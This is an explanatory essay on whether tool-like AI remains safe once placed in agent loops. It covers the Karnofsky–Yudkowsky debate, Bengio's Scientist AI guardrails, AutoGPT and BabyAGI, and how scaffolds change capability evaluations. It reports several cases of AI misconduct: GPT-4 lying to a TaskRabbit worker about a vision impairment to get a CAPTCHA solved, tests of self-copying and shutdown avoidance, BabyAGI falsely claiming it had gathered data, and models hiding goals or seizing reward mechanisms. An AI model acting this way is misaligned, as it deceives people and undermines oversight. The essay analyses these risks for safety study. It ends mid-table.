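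## Do arguments that tool-like AI is safe survive when the tool is put in a loop?

Several well-known arguments hold that AI would be safer if it answered questions instead of acting. Each assumes a boundary around the AI system, and most of the people who made these arguments knew that someone could put the answering part inside a program that acts. Some of the arguments hold up much better than others when someone does.

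### Google Maps without the driver

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. He drew the boundary around the deployed system, "the complete software package including the display of the map itself", and left out the driver.

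According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent executes the action. *Tools versus agents*, a response to him, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who reads both plans can reject the first, but an agent carries out whichever scores higher.

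Karnofsky's claim about Google Maps holds because he did not argue from a part to the whole. He acknowledged that some software can run in an "agent mode" and recommended that developers leave out the execution step, so his argument depends on their continuing to do so. He expected tools to be the default because nearly all the software he knew could run as a tool. But he also suggested that a tool could propose which data to collect, and that developers could drop some of the human reviews of those proposals once the steps had proved reliable. A system that gathers data without review is partly an agent under the working criteria.

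Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that most software acts without asking. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. His deeper objection was to the step where the tool shows its plan to a human. A map can show a route, but a plan for curing cancer may rest on a claim about protein folding that no human can check. Someone then has to specify what a good explanation is, and a program that picks explanations by their predicted effect on the reader is already choosing actions. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide, which meets the request by ending the disease at no cost.

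This objection applies only if the program chooses its wording for its effect. A fixed format, such as a list of options with scores, involves no such choice, and Karnofsky specified that neither step of a tool includes an instruction to maximise anything. However, a fixed format may not help with plans that users can't follow, and a superhuman AI would be most useful for those plans. The two men's exchange did not settle their disagreement about whether a simple procedure could explain such plans.

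### From three probabilities to an agent

Yudkowsky quotes a short program that Karnofsky wrote to illustrate his idea. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, keeps the action with the highest score and reports it in the last line. Changing that line to carry out the action instead is enough to make the program an agent.

Suppose the furniture maker is still two panels short and needs them by Friday. It has a predictor, a trained network that takes a description of a situation and an action, and outputs the probability of a stated event. For the event "two panels arrive by Friday", the predictor gives:

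- 0.2 if the company waits for the timber supplier to send them
- 0.5 if it orders them from a second supplier
- 0.9 if it books a driver to collect them from the timber supplier's warehouse

The predictor only outputs numbers, and nothing happens when it does. An engineer then adds a few lines of code:

```
for each action in the list:
    score = predictor("two panels arrive by Friday", action)
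best = the action with the highest score
execute(best)
```

The program books the driver. If the probabilities are accurate, it gets the panels on time in 90% of such cases, compared with about 53% for a program that picks an action at random. If the road to the warehouse floods and someone adds this to the input, the third probability might fall to 0.1, and the program would order from the second supplier.

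The engineer can also put these lines in a loop that records what happened and runs them again. Suppose the driver comes back empty-handed on Wednesday, and the second supplier still has a 0.5 probability of delivering. If the two failures are unrelated, the overall chance of success rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The program now meets the working criteria for an agent, because it pursues a goal over several steps, acts on its surroundings and adjusts to the results without anyone intervening.

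The predictor is not an agent, but the program built with it is, so the transfer premise fails here.

The goal comes from the code. If the engineer replaces "highest" with "lowest" and leaves the predictor's weights unchanged, the program works towards delay. It waits for the timber supplier, and the panels arrive on time in only 20% of cases.

### What the derivation does not show

None of this is evidence that the predictor had a hidden aim. Its outputs are identical in both versions of the program, so we don't need to assume it preferred delivery to explain why one version gets the panels. Evidence of a hidden aim could be, for example, errors that consistently push people's decisions in one direction.

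The derivation also doesn't show that a wrapped predictor is as dangerous as a model trained from start to finish to achieve goals. Anyone can read the wrapped predictor's goal and list of actions in the code, and can disable the system by deleting a line. A model trained to achieve goals stores what it learned in its weights, which developers can't simply read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model can behave as intended throughout training and testing and then pursue something else in use. The paper also warns that a model trained to maximise reward might seize control of the reward mechanism, which a program that only chooses among three deliveries can't do.

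These advantages shrink as the loop becomes more capable. Yudkowsky notes that no program can check every possible action for a general problem, so some component has to propose promising ones. If that component is a second trained network, reading the code no longer reveals everything the program might do.

The selection step also tends to pick actions that the predictor overrates. Suppose the list includes a fourth action that works 30% of the time, but the predictor gives it a 95% chance. A person who asks only about the driver never sees this error, but the program picks the fourth action every time. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top score is an overestimate. A predictor can therefore be accurate on average and still lead to bad decisions in a loop.

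Even perfect predictions would not make the program safe, because it scores only whether the panels arrive. If taking two panels set aside for another customer gave a 0.97 probability of arrival, the program would take them.

### Services and characters

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) criticised the habit of picturing superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. His alternative is a comprehensive set of AI services, each performing particular tasks. This draws the boundary around the individual service. A company that buys translation from one service and bookkeeping from another doesn't thereby acquire an agent. But if it sets up a service that reads invoices to trigger another that sends payments, the result may be a system like the furniture maker's invoice program. The services model remains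 a plausible account of how AI could become very capable without one all-purpose agent, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will assemble such an agent from the services.

Another argument draws a boundary inside the model's output. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator, which can produce characters with goals without having those goals itself. Shanahan and colleagues made a related distinction in 2023, describing chatbots as playing roles.

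Saying that the model is only playing a role may describe it well, but this offers little protection once the model is in a loop. If the model continues a script about a diligent bookkeeper and its text includes a payment request, the scaffold sends real money. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that a user tricked into making a payment would hardly be consoled to learn that the AI was only playing a role.

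Bengio and colleagues agree that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed. But they say a scaffold can use it in a goal-directed way by including a goal in the input at every step, so that the output approximates what a person with that goal would have written. They add that developers typically make models goal-directed through further training on instructions and human feedback. The simulator argument therefore fits models before this training better than it fits the chatbots most people use.

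### Why people close the loop

If a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent, the safety of tools depends partly on whether people will want to add them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that they will, mainly because of competition. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, faster software can never more than double the program's speed, while a competitor without an overseer has no such limit. Users also prefer results to advice, just as people who ask for directions do so because they want to reach a destination.

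A system administrator made a similar point in the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The administrator routinely writes a program to answer a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer, so with enough data the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, and better whenever choosing its own experiments or training data helps. But Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include attention, the mechanism a neural network uses to weight some parts of its input more than others. A developer can use attention in a system that only displays answers, so the success of attention doesn't show that a useful AI needs access to a bank account.

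The argument from competition doesn't have this weakness, and events have largely supported it. In 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI put language models in loops, and by 2025 leading companies were increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents, as Bengio and colleagues observed. This doesn't prove that every tool will become an agent. A tool can remain a tool if someone accepts the disadvantages of keeping it that way, and Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change.

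### A predictor designed to have no goals

The most developed proposal for a tool-like AI is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI". In the 2025 version, one component generates theories that explain observed data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory between questions.

Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on three "pillars of agency": affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (its tendency to favour some outcomes over others) and intelligence (which includes its knowledge and ability to reason). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the loss-of-control risks that concern them. Their Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very limited affordances.

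They also describe how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, using a method that closely resembles the furniture maker's program. The user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, external software carries out the answers, and the resulting observations go into the next question. They warn that users could do this intentionally or by accident. Their safeguards include a second copy of the Scientist AI that blocks risky questions and answers, but they stress that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

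The same system could act as a guardrail for someone else's agent. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and the surrounding software would reject the action if the probability was too high. In the furniture maker's case, the guardrail might estimate a 0.7 probability that taking another customer's panels breaks a rule against harming customers. With a threshold of 0.05, the software would reject that action and could book the driver instead. The whole program would still be an agent, though a more restricted one. The authors say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and that its effectiveness against an agent that hides its goals is uncertain.

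### What the 2026 safety argument covers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of the proposal into a formal argument. Many of them work at LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Their central requirement is that training never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, only for how well those answers fit a fixed set of data.

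They consider a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Their theorem states that

probability of training a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective and defines R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These two values are invented, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute the real ones in practice.

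They expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all of them. But they don't claim that the errors are independent. A predictor that misread one common expression of distress could get thousands of conversations wrong.

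The theorem covers only the predictor with its guardrail. The paper excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built with the predictor, and it says that any agency the system needs should come from code that people can audit. The argument therefore still holds when the predictor is put in a loop, because the paper never claims that a product built with the predictor isn't an agent.

A loop also makes it harder to rely on the guardrail, which checks each answer separately. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 1 or more. One answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, and the next raises it from 2% to 4%. Both pass, because they raise the log-odds by only about 0.70 and 0.71. Together they raise the log-odds by about 1.42, which the guardrail would have blocked in a single answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say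 developers must separately check or assume that the total risk is acceptable. One of their suggestions is a budget for risk across all answers.

### Hidden goals and self-fulfilling forecasts

A harder criticism is that the predictor might have goals. Training could accidentally produce a network that pursues an aim of its own, gives plausible explanations and distorts only the few answers that matter. This could happen even if training doesn't reward such behaviour.

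Bengio and colleagues reply that the aim would either show up in the explanations, which people can audit, or require a sustained pattern of errors. Training penalises errors, and they argue that very few predictors would have this particular pattern, though their reply includes no measurement of how few. They concede that a network could contain beliefs it can't express in words, and that their design only partly solves this problem. The reply also depends on R being small, which they describe as a conjecture not yet established for specific scenarios.

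A predictor can also be part of a loop that nobody programmed, because people act on its forecasts. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps, which change the traffic they predict when enough drivers follow their directions. In such cases, several forecasts could each come true if published, and something has to determine which one people receive.

The 2026 paper describes a simple case in which a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each round. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that becomes the real probability. Any forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker by choosing which accurate forecast to publish.

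The paper's formal version of indifference to consequences requires symmetry. If the predictor's forecasts push the marker right at position 3, they must push it equally hard to the left at position −3. The predictor then can't steer the marker to position 5 from every position, because that would require a push to the right at both 3 and −3. The paper acknowledges that it could still steer the marker to 0. The paper requires this symmetry only of the training process, since an imperfectly trained predictor can break it.

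Bengio hopes to extend the guarantees to agents and, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing them. Critics doubt that the approach would be as reliable in practice and worry that it will arrive too late. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research and says that the published argument does not by itself cover them. A guarantee for such an agent would have to cover the code that chooses its actions as well as the predictor.

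### When a rule depends on autonomy

In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed that the strictest controls apply to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. As with the three pillars, a system lacking one of the three properties is supposed to be much less dangerous. Whether a particular AI has all three can depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

A capable language model without a scaffold may be highly general and intelligent but have little autonomy. If a customer adds a loop and tools, the deployed system may be autonomous as well, even though the model's weights are the same. A regulator that assessed only models could miss this system, and one that assessed only deployed systems might not find it until a customer with no AI expertise was already running it.

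The regulator could instead ask what the model can do with readily available scaffolds. This would catch the risk earlier, but it would also cover many models whose developers sell them only as tools. The furniture maker's invoice program, by contrast, has considerable autonomy but handles only invoices, so the deployed system would probably escape the strictest controls even if the model inside it met the test.

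## What did AutoGPT and BabyAGI show in 2023?

In the spring of 2023, many people ran a language model in the kind of loop that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about eleven years earlier. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March. By early April, two open-source programs, AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) and BabyAGI, let anyone with an OpenAI account give a model a goal and leave it to work out the steps. An outside group had tried something similar before GPT-4's release.

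### The test before the release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. ARC put the model in "a simple read-execute-print loop" that ran code the model wrote, let it reason in text before acting, and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more and set up further copies.

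ARC found early versions of GPT-4, run in one particular loop, "ineffective" at this. It had no access to the released version, which could take in longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and it could not fine-tune any version. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both that access and fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, which has since described the work as an informal pilot and not an audit, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

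In one famous episode from the test, the model had to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and in its reply it claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes the whole sequence, which involved more human help than OpenAI's summary mentions. The loop had no browser yet, so a researcher clicked and typed on the model's instructions and described the resulting pages in text. When another CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model planned to delegate it to a copy of itself, which could not see images either. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the TaskRabbit worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved them too slowly,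 and the researcher ended the test after the last puzzle expired.

The model generated the false excuse itself, although the researchers' prompt had already supplied a fake name. But a researcher helped the model, running in a loop, to hire the worker, so the episode is weak evidence of what the model and loop would have done alone. ARC Evals explains that researchers allowed such help to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. For their later report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from models and tools and no longer helped when the agents got stuck.

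GPT-4 did better in another test in the system card, in which a tester connected an early version to tools for searching papers, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model and tools together found similar compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one and received it at home. OpenAI concluded that powerful AI systems should be evaluated in context, because models are deployed alongside tools, organisations and people.

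### Two programs within weeks

Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small software company in Edinburgh, created AutoGPT. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, says it was uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. But GitHub's data, cited in the project summary *AutoGPT*, put the repository's creation on 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release. The 30 March post, reproduced in DirectIndustry's *What is Auto-GPT* (2023), announced the "latest demo", so there had probably been earlier demos.

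Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, noticed people asking ChatGPT to be the co-founder of their startup and then doing what it suggested. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalled asking himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" He shared a first version of the program on Twitter on 28 March, then cut it to 140 lines, of which 105 were code. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The project's description, *babyagi*, says Nakajima "does not mean to imply that this is AGI".

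Both men's programs used GPT-4 by sending text to OpenAI's servers and receiving text back, as any other paying developer's program could, so neither man needed access to the model's weights.

### BabyAGI's loop

BabyAGI starts with an objective and a list containing one task. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take the first task off the list and send it to the model along with the objective.
2. Store the model's answer in a database.
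3. Ask the model for new tasks, given the objective, the latest answer and the tasks still on the list.
4. Ask the model to put the list in order.

LangChain makes software for linking model calls. Its *BabyAGI User Guide* includes the code and a log of three cycles with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today".

| Cycle | Task | Model's answer | Tasks waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
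| 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps, the last of which is to publish the report | 5 |
| 2 | Gather data on the day's expected temperatures | "I have gathered data", with a low of 55°F and a high of 68°F | 9 |
| 3 | Check the current weather | 65°F and clear, with an expected range of 60 to 70°F | 8, plus any new ones |

The program stopped there, before writing a report, because LangChain had limited it to three cycles. The temperatures were made up, since this version had no connection to a weather service, and the two forecasts disagree.

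The list kept growing because the code removes one task per cycle and adds as many as the model proposes. The prompt for step 4 also includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks," and no step checks whether the program has met its objective. In LangChain's version, the memory is of limited use because the prompt for each new task includes the names of up to five finished tasks but not their results.

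Under the working criteria, this program was not quite an agent. It pursued a goal over several steps without help and revised its list as it went, but it never acted on anything outside itself. LangChain describes it as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". Nakajima's original version did not act on its answers either, according to Kahn, but other developers soon built versions that did.

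### AutoGPT's loop

AutoGPT could act from the start. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the text that AutoGPT sent to the model on 18 April. The text begins with a role, "Entrepreneur-GPT", and three goals, the first of which is "Increase net worth". It then lists 19 commands, including ones to search the web, write a file, run a program, do nothing, and declare the task complete.

The model had to reply in a fixed format with two parts: its "thoughts", which included reasoning, a plan and some self-criticism, and one command with its inputs. AutoGPT ran the command, added the result and the model's reply to the next prompt, and used that prompt to get another command.

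In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer describes working through this loop by hand with GPT-4. The goal was to write a short story about flowers. The model's first command was a web search for types of flowers and their meanings. Its second started a language-model helper to propose story ideas, but did not pass on the search results. Later, to choose the best idea, the model wrote a program to pick the one with the highest rating. According to the model's written reasoning, the ratings had come from another helper. The developer thought the program unnecessary and added a command that let the model simply state its choice.

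The model's first plan also included making a cover image and tweeting the story. Neither was in the goal, but both were in the list of commands. The tools a system is given can therefore influence what it tries to do, as well as what it can do.

In April a user gave AutoGPT the task of destroying humanity. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* records the result under the name ChaosGPT. ChaosGPT made no progress, but it showed that the goal came from the user and the loop, not from the model.

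### What users and testers found

Interest in AutoGPT grew quickly. Its repository had over 157,000 stars, the 23rd most on GitHub, when the open-source organisation OpenUK wrote its profile *Toran Bruce Richards*. By June 2026 it had 184,965 stars and 46,141 forks, which are other users' copies of the code. A star is only a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. Kahn reports that early users had such programs look for sales leads, research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software.

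The programs often kept running after they had met their objective. In a longer run in LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the program had a web search tool, which gave it the real data it had lacked but didn't keep it focused on the goal. Its first answer was a short weather report (sunny, 70°F, light winds) that met the objective, but it continued for nine more cycles. It looked up averages for past weeks and reported making graphs, though it had no tool for drawing them. It also researched the past month's average wind speed twice, and got 3.2 metres per second the first time and 2.7 the second.

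This repetition cost money. BabyAGI calls the model three times per cycle, and more if it uses tools, so at one cycle a minute it makes at least 1,440 paid calls in eight hours, whether or not it achieves anything. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill. According to the developer who worked through AutoGPT's loop, a bug seemed to put each of the model's replies into the next prompt twice, which used up some of its short-term memory of about 4,000 words.

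Formal tests had mixed results. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a rival framework, reported that AutoGPT struggled with tasks that had complex rules, and that it was hard to get it to follow the instructions for a set of web browsing tasks. The rival framework's developers had an interest in the comparison. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) found that agents in AutoGPT's style outperformed systems trained to imitate recorded examples of the tasks. GPT-4 did best of the models tested, so the same kind of loop could work well or badly depending on the model and the task.

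### Alarm, enthusiasm and doubt

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, the alignment researcher Herd (2023) called the existing programs limited and error-prone. But their creators had built them in only days, and Herd took this as a sign that improvements would also come easily. Herd predicted an internet full of such bots within a year, and described ChaosGPT as "too stupid to get very far", though every better model would make it less so. A reader who had been imagining complicated ways for an AI to deceive its developers realised that someone could simply tell a later version to destroy the world.

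Herd also saw an advantage in the programs taking their goals and writing out their reasoning in English, because people could read what they were doing. The weather log is a reason to be careful, because the program's statement "I have gathered data" was readable but false. A person who read only the program's own account would have thought the work was going well.

*Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (Millidge, 2023) compares the model to a computer's processor and the scaffold to the program running on it. The same processor can run a chess game or a payroll, so examining the chip doesn't show whether the computer plays chess. Similarly, the same model can be part of an agent or of a program that only summarises books, and Millidge stressed that not every scaffolded program needs to be an agent.

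The comparison fails because language models are much less reliable than processors. Programmers can chain billions of processor operations together because processors almost never make mistakes. Language models make mistakes often, and an early error can spoil every later step. In a made-up example, suppose each call to a model succeeds 95% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them. A chain of 10 calls then succeeds about 60% of the time, and a chain of 30 only about 21%. With a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time per call, the chain of 30 succeeds about 97% of the time. A better model could therefore turn a nearly useless loop into a dependable one without any change to the loop itself.

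Others doubted that loops would achieve much. A commenter on *Scaffolded LLMs* thought scaffolding alone was unlikely to produce AGI, though some scaffolding would probably be part of it. *What is scaffolding* later noted that the rapid gains some had hoped for had not yet happened. According to DirectIndustry, Richards himself said that human supervision should remain essential.

### Easy to build, hard to make competent

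With very little code and no access to the weights, developers turned GPT-4 into a system that met a loose definition of agency, such as Herd's "things that flexibly pursue goals". GPT-4 itself still only output words, but AutoGPT's users were running a program that searched the web, wrote files and executed code in pursuit of a goal. A claim that the model was a tool therefore didn't apply to that program.

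AutoGPT and BabyAGI were very unreliable, but a system can pursue a goal without reaching it. Kenton and colleagues' mouse is still making decisions when it slips on the ice and misses the cheese. For a while, the programs' failures made the claim that they were only tools seem right, because software that couldn't finish a weather report hardly seemed able to act in the world. The failures were good evidence that loops built on the models of 2023 were unreliable, but poor evidence about later models, and they didn't support the claim that nothing was acting.

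Progress was slower than alarmed observers had expected. In a later comment, Herd gave three reasons: models needed special training before they could reason well step by step, agents read web pages poorly until models could process images, and companies had been more interested in building better models than better agents. The first two were mainly limits of the models, and developers overcame them largely by improving the models, though better scaffolds also helped.

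By late 2026, agents built on the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. BabyAGI's original script is now archived. *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* credits it with teaching thousands of developers the basic pattern, even though it "didn't solve real problems well". People still want to run such a loop at home. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can work with email and files. Users choose which company's model to connect to it. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, didn't train any of those models, just as Richards and Nakajima didn't train GPT-4.

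## How quickly can a scaffold outdate a claim about what a model can do?

A claim that a model can't do something can become false while the model stays the same. Steinberger extended what several companies' models could do by writing OpenClaw, without changing their weights. A scaffold released the day after a test can make the test's conclusion outdated. How often this happens depends on how much people can add to a finished model and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, an effort evaluators call *elicitation*.

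### Improving a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted what they called post-training enhancements into five types:

- Prompting changes the text the model receives, for example by including a solved example or asking for step-by-step reasoning.
- Tools give the model the use of something like a calculator or a web browser.
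- Scaffolding splits up the work and passes text between several calls to the model.
- Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one, such as the one a second model rates highest.
- Data enhancements produce better examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data.

Many of these also use more computation at run time, which a user can increase without changing anything else by letting the model work for longer. Among them, only fine-tuning, which some tools require, changes the weights, so strictly speaking it creates a new model.

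To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues estimated each one's *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much training computation an efficiently trained model would need to reach the same benchmark score without the enhancement. Toolformer was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

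| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per run, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
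| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains exceeded 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, could often calculate only a lower bound, and had little confidence in any single estimate. For two of the three scaffolding techniques they studied, they had too little data to estimate a gain.

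The figures are also dated. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so we can't assume that a current model would gain as much from a scaffold as a 2023 model without that training did.

### Crossing a threshold without training

A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations is below 10^25, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. If someone adds a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model performs like one trained with 5 × 3 × 10^24 = 1.5 × 10^25 operations on the benchmark used to measure that gain, which is over the threshold. Its counted training compute is still 3 × 10^24, because writing a scaffold involves no training.

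Any gain above about 3.3 would have been enough. Fine-tuning wouldn't have changed the count much either. If it had added 1% to the original count, the total would have risen to 3.03 × 10^24.

The example shows that performance on a particular task can change a lot while the count of training operations stays the same. The smaller model still isn't equivalent to the larger one, because extra training usually helps with many kinds of task, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. The larger model can also use the same scaffold, and may then be ahead again.

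### One model, several scaffolds

The most direct evidence comes from studies that changed the scaffold but kept the same model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks, and for some benchmarks they compared a scaffold built for the task with a general-purpose one. The task-specific scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on fixing software.

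A later version of the scientific benchmark produced a much more striking gap. In each of its 39 tasks, an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from the paper's code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting in two scaffolds. It solved 20 tasks with CORE-Agent, which was written for this benchmark, and 37 with OpenAI's Codex. A tester who used only CORE-Agent could easily have concluded that GPT-5.4 was unreliable at this work.

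Anthropic's Opus 4.6, though, solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, compared with 36 in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the reasoning settings differed, but CORE-Agent, the worst scaffold tested for one model, was at least as good as any other tested for Opus 4.6.

Public leaderboards show similar differences, though under less controlled conditions. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Among scaffolds running the same model, the gap between the best and worst was typically 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 problems, depending on which of nine scaffolds ran it. Different teams submitted these results at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap.

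One team submitted a scaffold under the same name three times, each time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. The software presumably improved between submissions. The model may have changed too, since Liu and colleagues had to merge inconsistent model labels by hand, and one label could cover more than one version.

A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model needs to complete a task. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes a small open model that completed the same software task in two scaffolds. It used 17,416 tokens in one and 2,418,828, or 139 times as many, in the other. A tester who set a limit of one million tokens would have recorded a success in the first scaffold and a failure in the second.

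### From below 1% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple, unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Within months, changes to models and scaffolds made this result obsolete.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's version. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary.

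OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect with a newer model. ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. Those two runs used different reasoning settings. When both scaffolds used the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at the low setting they were 17.5% and 98.0%.

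Most of the rise from below 1% to 62.7% probably came from better models, since ARC Prize kept its standard scaffold simple and the same for every company. The rest came from the scaffold. ARC Prize now reports both scores because the one from the standard scaffold compares models under equal, minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

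### Letting the same model run longer

Sometimes raising the token limit is enough to outdate a claim about what a model can do, even without a better scaffold. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran models on its own private cybersecurity tests with much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

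AISI mainly increased the token budget, although it also added a way to summarise earlier work so that models could use the extra tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates.

Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, a tester who stopped at 8 million tokens would report about 16%. Attempts at 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

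AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the effects of token budget and model separately. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on simulated networks. Newer models also did better with the budget fixed at 10 million. On a 32-step test, the average rose from 1.7 steps with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

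Larger inference budgets don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models with the same simple scaffold and measured how much the models gained from budgets larger than those published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
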